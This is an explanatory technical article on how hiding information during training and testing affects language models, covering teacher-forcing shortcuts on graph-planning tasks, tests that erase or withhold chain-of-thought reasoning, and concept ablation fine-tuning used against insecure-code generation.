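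Under teacher forcing, the model sees "5, 3" when it has to predict 7. It can look up the connection that starts at 3, and do the same at every later step. Only the choice of 3 requires planning. Once the model has learned the lookup, all the remaining training signal comes from that one token, and partly correct methods earn no credit. If a solution combines five operations, each chosen from ten candidates, only one of the 100,000 combinations produces the right answer.

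Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs with *d* arms, they picked the right arm about 1/*d* of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, even if it led away from the goal.

This is a case of undertraining. Like Pomerleau's ditch, the revealed tokens are an easy cue, so training does little to teach the model anything harder. An unfamiliar input cannot explain the failure, because at the first decision the model has the same information in training and in use.

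Two changes to training support this account. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, solved the task because each step was then a lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the revealed answer with a meaningless repeated token, in training and in use. This worked on some easier graphs, but most models trained this way could not learn even the training examples.

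#### Work since 2024

The failure is easy to reproduce. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found chance-level results on graphs of several sizes. The implications for language models are more disputed. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that teacher forcing would also harm tasks such as story-writing, where an author may need to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it, but they did not test this.

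Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, considers that conjecture unfounded or at least very limited, because small changes make the task learnable. One is to mask some of the revealed tokens at random, or replace them with wrong ones, and otherwise train as usual. If the model has to predict 7 without seeing 3, it can work back one step from the goal, which is an easier version of the full problem, and build up from there to the first decision. Frydenlund argues that this practice on smaller problems matters more than blocking the shortcut. The method still works less well as the graphs grow.

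Huang, Zhou and colleagues left the correct tokens visible but trained models to predict several tokens ahead (*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026). On graphs with two arms, a model trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy, while one trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% with half a million examples. After training, both models wrote one token at a time.

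They then used graphs that branch at every point, so that the previous token never determines the next one. Ordinary training began to work, which confirms that the shortcut had been harmful. Predicting further ahead still did better in most settings, so it had benefits beyond removing the shortcut. On a set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction, but on an arithmetic puzzle only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

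Other training objectives succeed too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state, and the model solved close to 100% of the problems on every graph type tested. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words, can also solve the task.

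### Removing written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Deleting this reasoning from a trained model's input tests how much the model relies on it. Testing whether the reasoning was needed requires training a model to answer without it.

When a question fully specifies a problem, the model's reasoning adds no information about it in Shannon's sense, because the model derives that reasoning from the question. The reasoning can still add a great deal of usable information, much as decrypting a message does.

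Early studies tested only finished models or offered substitutes for the reasoning. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it in 2023, and the answer often stayed the same. Two studies from 2024 found that meaningless filler or pause tokens could reproduce some of the gains from reasoning. Some researchers took such results as evidence that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

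#### Models trained without the steps

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of removal on a task where each step depends on the one before. The model receives a sequence of elements from a mathematical group and has to combine them into one. With the group A₅, this is like receiving a list of rotations and naming the single rotation with the same effect. There are 60 possibilities, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time.

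| Written steps | Short sequences | Long sequences |
|---|---|---|
| shown/shown | All correct | All correct |
| shown/hidden | Chance | Chance |
| hidden/hidden | High accuracy | Chance |

Models that wrote down each intermediate result solved sequences of every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models trained without the intermediate results did well on short sequences, so the drop there was a mismatch loss, caused by testing models without text they had been trained to use. Models trained this way still failed on long sequences, though adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones. The erasure test alone would have made the intermediate results seem essential at every length.

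The theory behind this result starts from the fixed number of layers in a transformer. Information passes through those layers once per token, so a model that answers immediately can perform only a limited number of operations in a row. Writing a token and reading it back allows another pass. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and limited size can reach, and prove that

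accuracy with the reasoning erased ≤ ceiling.

This ceiling applies however the model was trained. It also applies when filler tokens or a restatement of the question replace the reasoning, as long as the replacement does not depend on the reasoning's content. Filler can therefore help a model approach the ceiling but not exceed it.

Retraining gives a lower bound on what a model can do without written steps, which can be far below the upper bound given by the ceiling. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models on star-shaped graphs to name only the correct first step, so the models had no revealed path to exploit. A small transformer learned to look up to three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. Every model trained on six-step problems remained at chance. Yet models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step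 problems, so they could do more than direct training had taught them. The paper also cites earlier work in which small models looked at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

When the researchers trained a model to write out the backward search first, it solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Writing out the steps therefore made this task much easier to learn, even at depths where a model could solve it without them.

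#### Mathematics problems

For real mathematics, nobody knows how accurate a model could become if it were trained to answer without reasoning. He et al. erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. They did not train matching models to answer these problems directly, so part of the drop may have come from testing the models in a condition they were not trained for.

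Their other tests help explain the 2023 results. When they kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. So even if truncating the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have needed the early steps and gained nothing from the later ones. Shuffling whole sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning. Once the reasoning is written, the model mainly has to find the answer in it.

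*Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. It added examples without reasoning to the training data of Qwen3-8B. On school mathematics, accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 90.3%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for high-school students, replies shrank to a fifth of their length and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 43.3%. Written reasoning seems to matter much more for the harder problems.

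The training data still included reasoning, so this is not a clean hidden/hidden test. Accuracy dropped noticeably even when only 1% of the examples lacked reasoning. The researchers suspect that such examples switch the model into a habit of answering directly. If so, some of the drop in accuracy reflects what the model had learned to attempt, and a model trained for longer on direct answers might do better.

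The way developers mark missing reasoning affects what a model learns, just as the value used to replace a hidden input does. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies fine-tuning on answers that come without reasoning. If each example contains an empty reasoning section, ordinary training rewards the model for leaving that section empty. Excluding the section from the loss removes this reward, while the model still learns from the answer. Developers can exclude the section when they want to preserve the model's reasoning, and include it when they want the model to leave the section empty to test whether it can do without reasoning.

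### Switching off internal features

Researchers can also hide information after it has entered the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as "insecure code" may correspond to a direction in them. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives the smallest change that removes a direction *v* from the activations *h*:

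h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) · v.

If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Other methods set chosen activations to zero or to their average. All of these methods can produce internal states that the model never reached in training, so the problems of choosing a replacement value apply here too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that switching off a concept can reveal whether a model uses it, but not how.

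**Concept ablation fine-tuning** hides chosen features inside a model by setting them to zero while it trains on new data, then restores them in testing. While a feature is zero, the weights applied to it have no effect on the output, so changing them would not reduce the training error. Suppose an unwanted feature *u* and a wanted feature *w* fit the training data equally well, and the model's score is a·u + b·w, with both weights starting at zero. Ordinary training increases both weights. If *u* is set to zero during training, only *b* increases, and *a* is still zero when *u* is restored.

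#### An unwanted behaviour at 88% and at 0%

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the idea to small language models that had learned to write insecure code. The training examples carried warnings such as "do not use", but these hardly helped. Models trained with the warnings wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% for an untrained baseline.

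Enkhbayar then identified four features that were unusually active when a model wrote insecure code. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off the four features after fine-tuning left the rate of insecure code at 88%. When the model was fine-tuned with them switched off, the rate was 0%, with only a modest loss of general programming ability.

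Enkhbayar explains the contrast by proposing that other pathways in the finished model compensate when the four features are off. The paper does not test this, and the second result counts somewhat against it. If other pathways could produce insecure code without the four features, they should have still been able to do so when the model was trained with those features off.

There are at least three other explanations. One is that other features may have been sufficient all along. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever an internal score exceeds 1, and the four features together add 2 to the score while some other features together add another 2. Removing the four lowers the score from 4 to 2, so the model still writes insecure code, even though the other features contribute no more than before. This resembles the earlier example of identical inputs, where hiding one at a time understates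 how much the pair matters.

The four features may also accompany insecure code without causing it. Amplifying them by a factor of two or five had no significant effect either, which fits this explanation, but a rate near 88% leaves little room for an increase. Finally, the extra fine-tuning alone may have removed the behaviour. The paper reports no comparison with the same fine-tuning with the features left on, or with an equal number of random features turned off.

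| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Other features compensate | Measure their activity with the four on and off | It rises when the four are off |
| Other features were already sufficient | Switch off larger groups together | The behaviour disappears without any earlier rise in activity |
| The four are by-products | Switch them on while the model writes safe code | The code stays safe |
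| Fine-tuning removed the behaviour | Repeat it with the four on, or with random features off | The rate also falls to about 0% |

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* shows the value of a matched control.

This 2026 paper fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, to predict patients' deaths. During training, it blocked either features related to mortality or the same number of features related to artefacts in the data. Blocking the artefact features improved both measures of performance, while blocking the mortality features made both worse. Blocking features in general therefore cannot explain the improvement. The comparison covers only blocking during training, so it does not show the effect of switching off the same features in a finished model.
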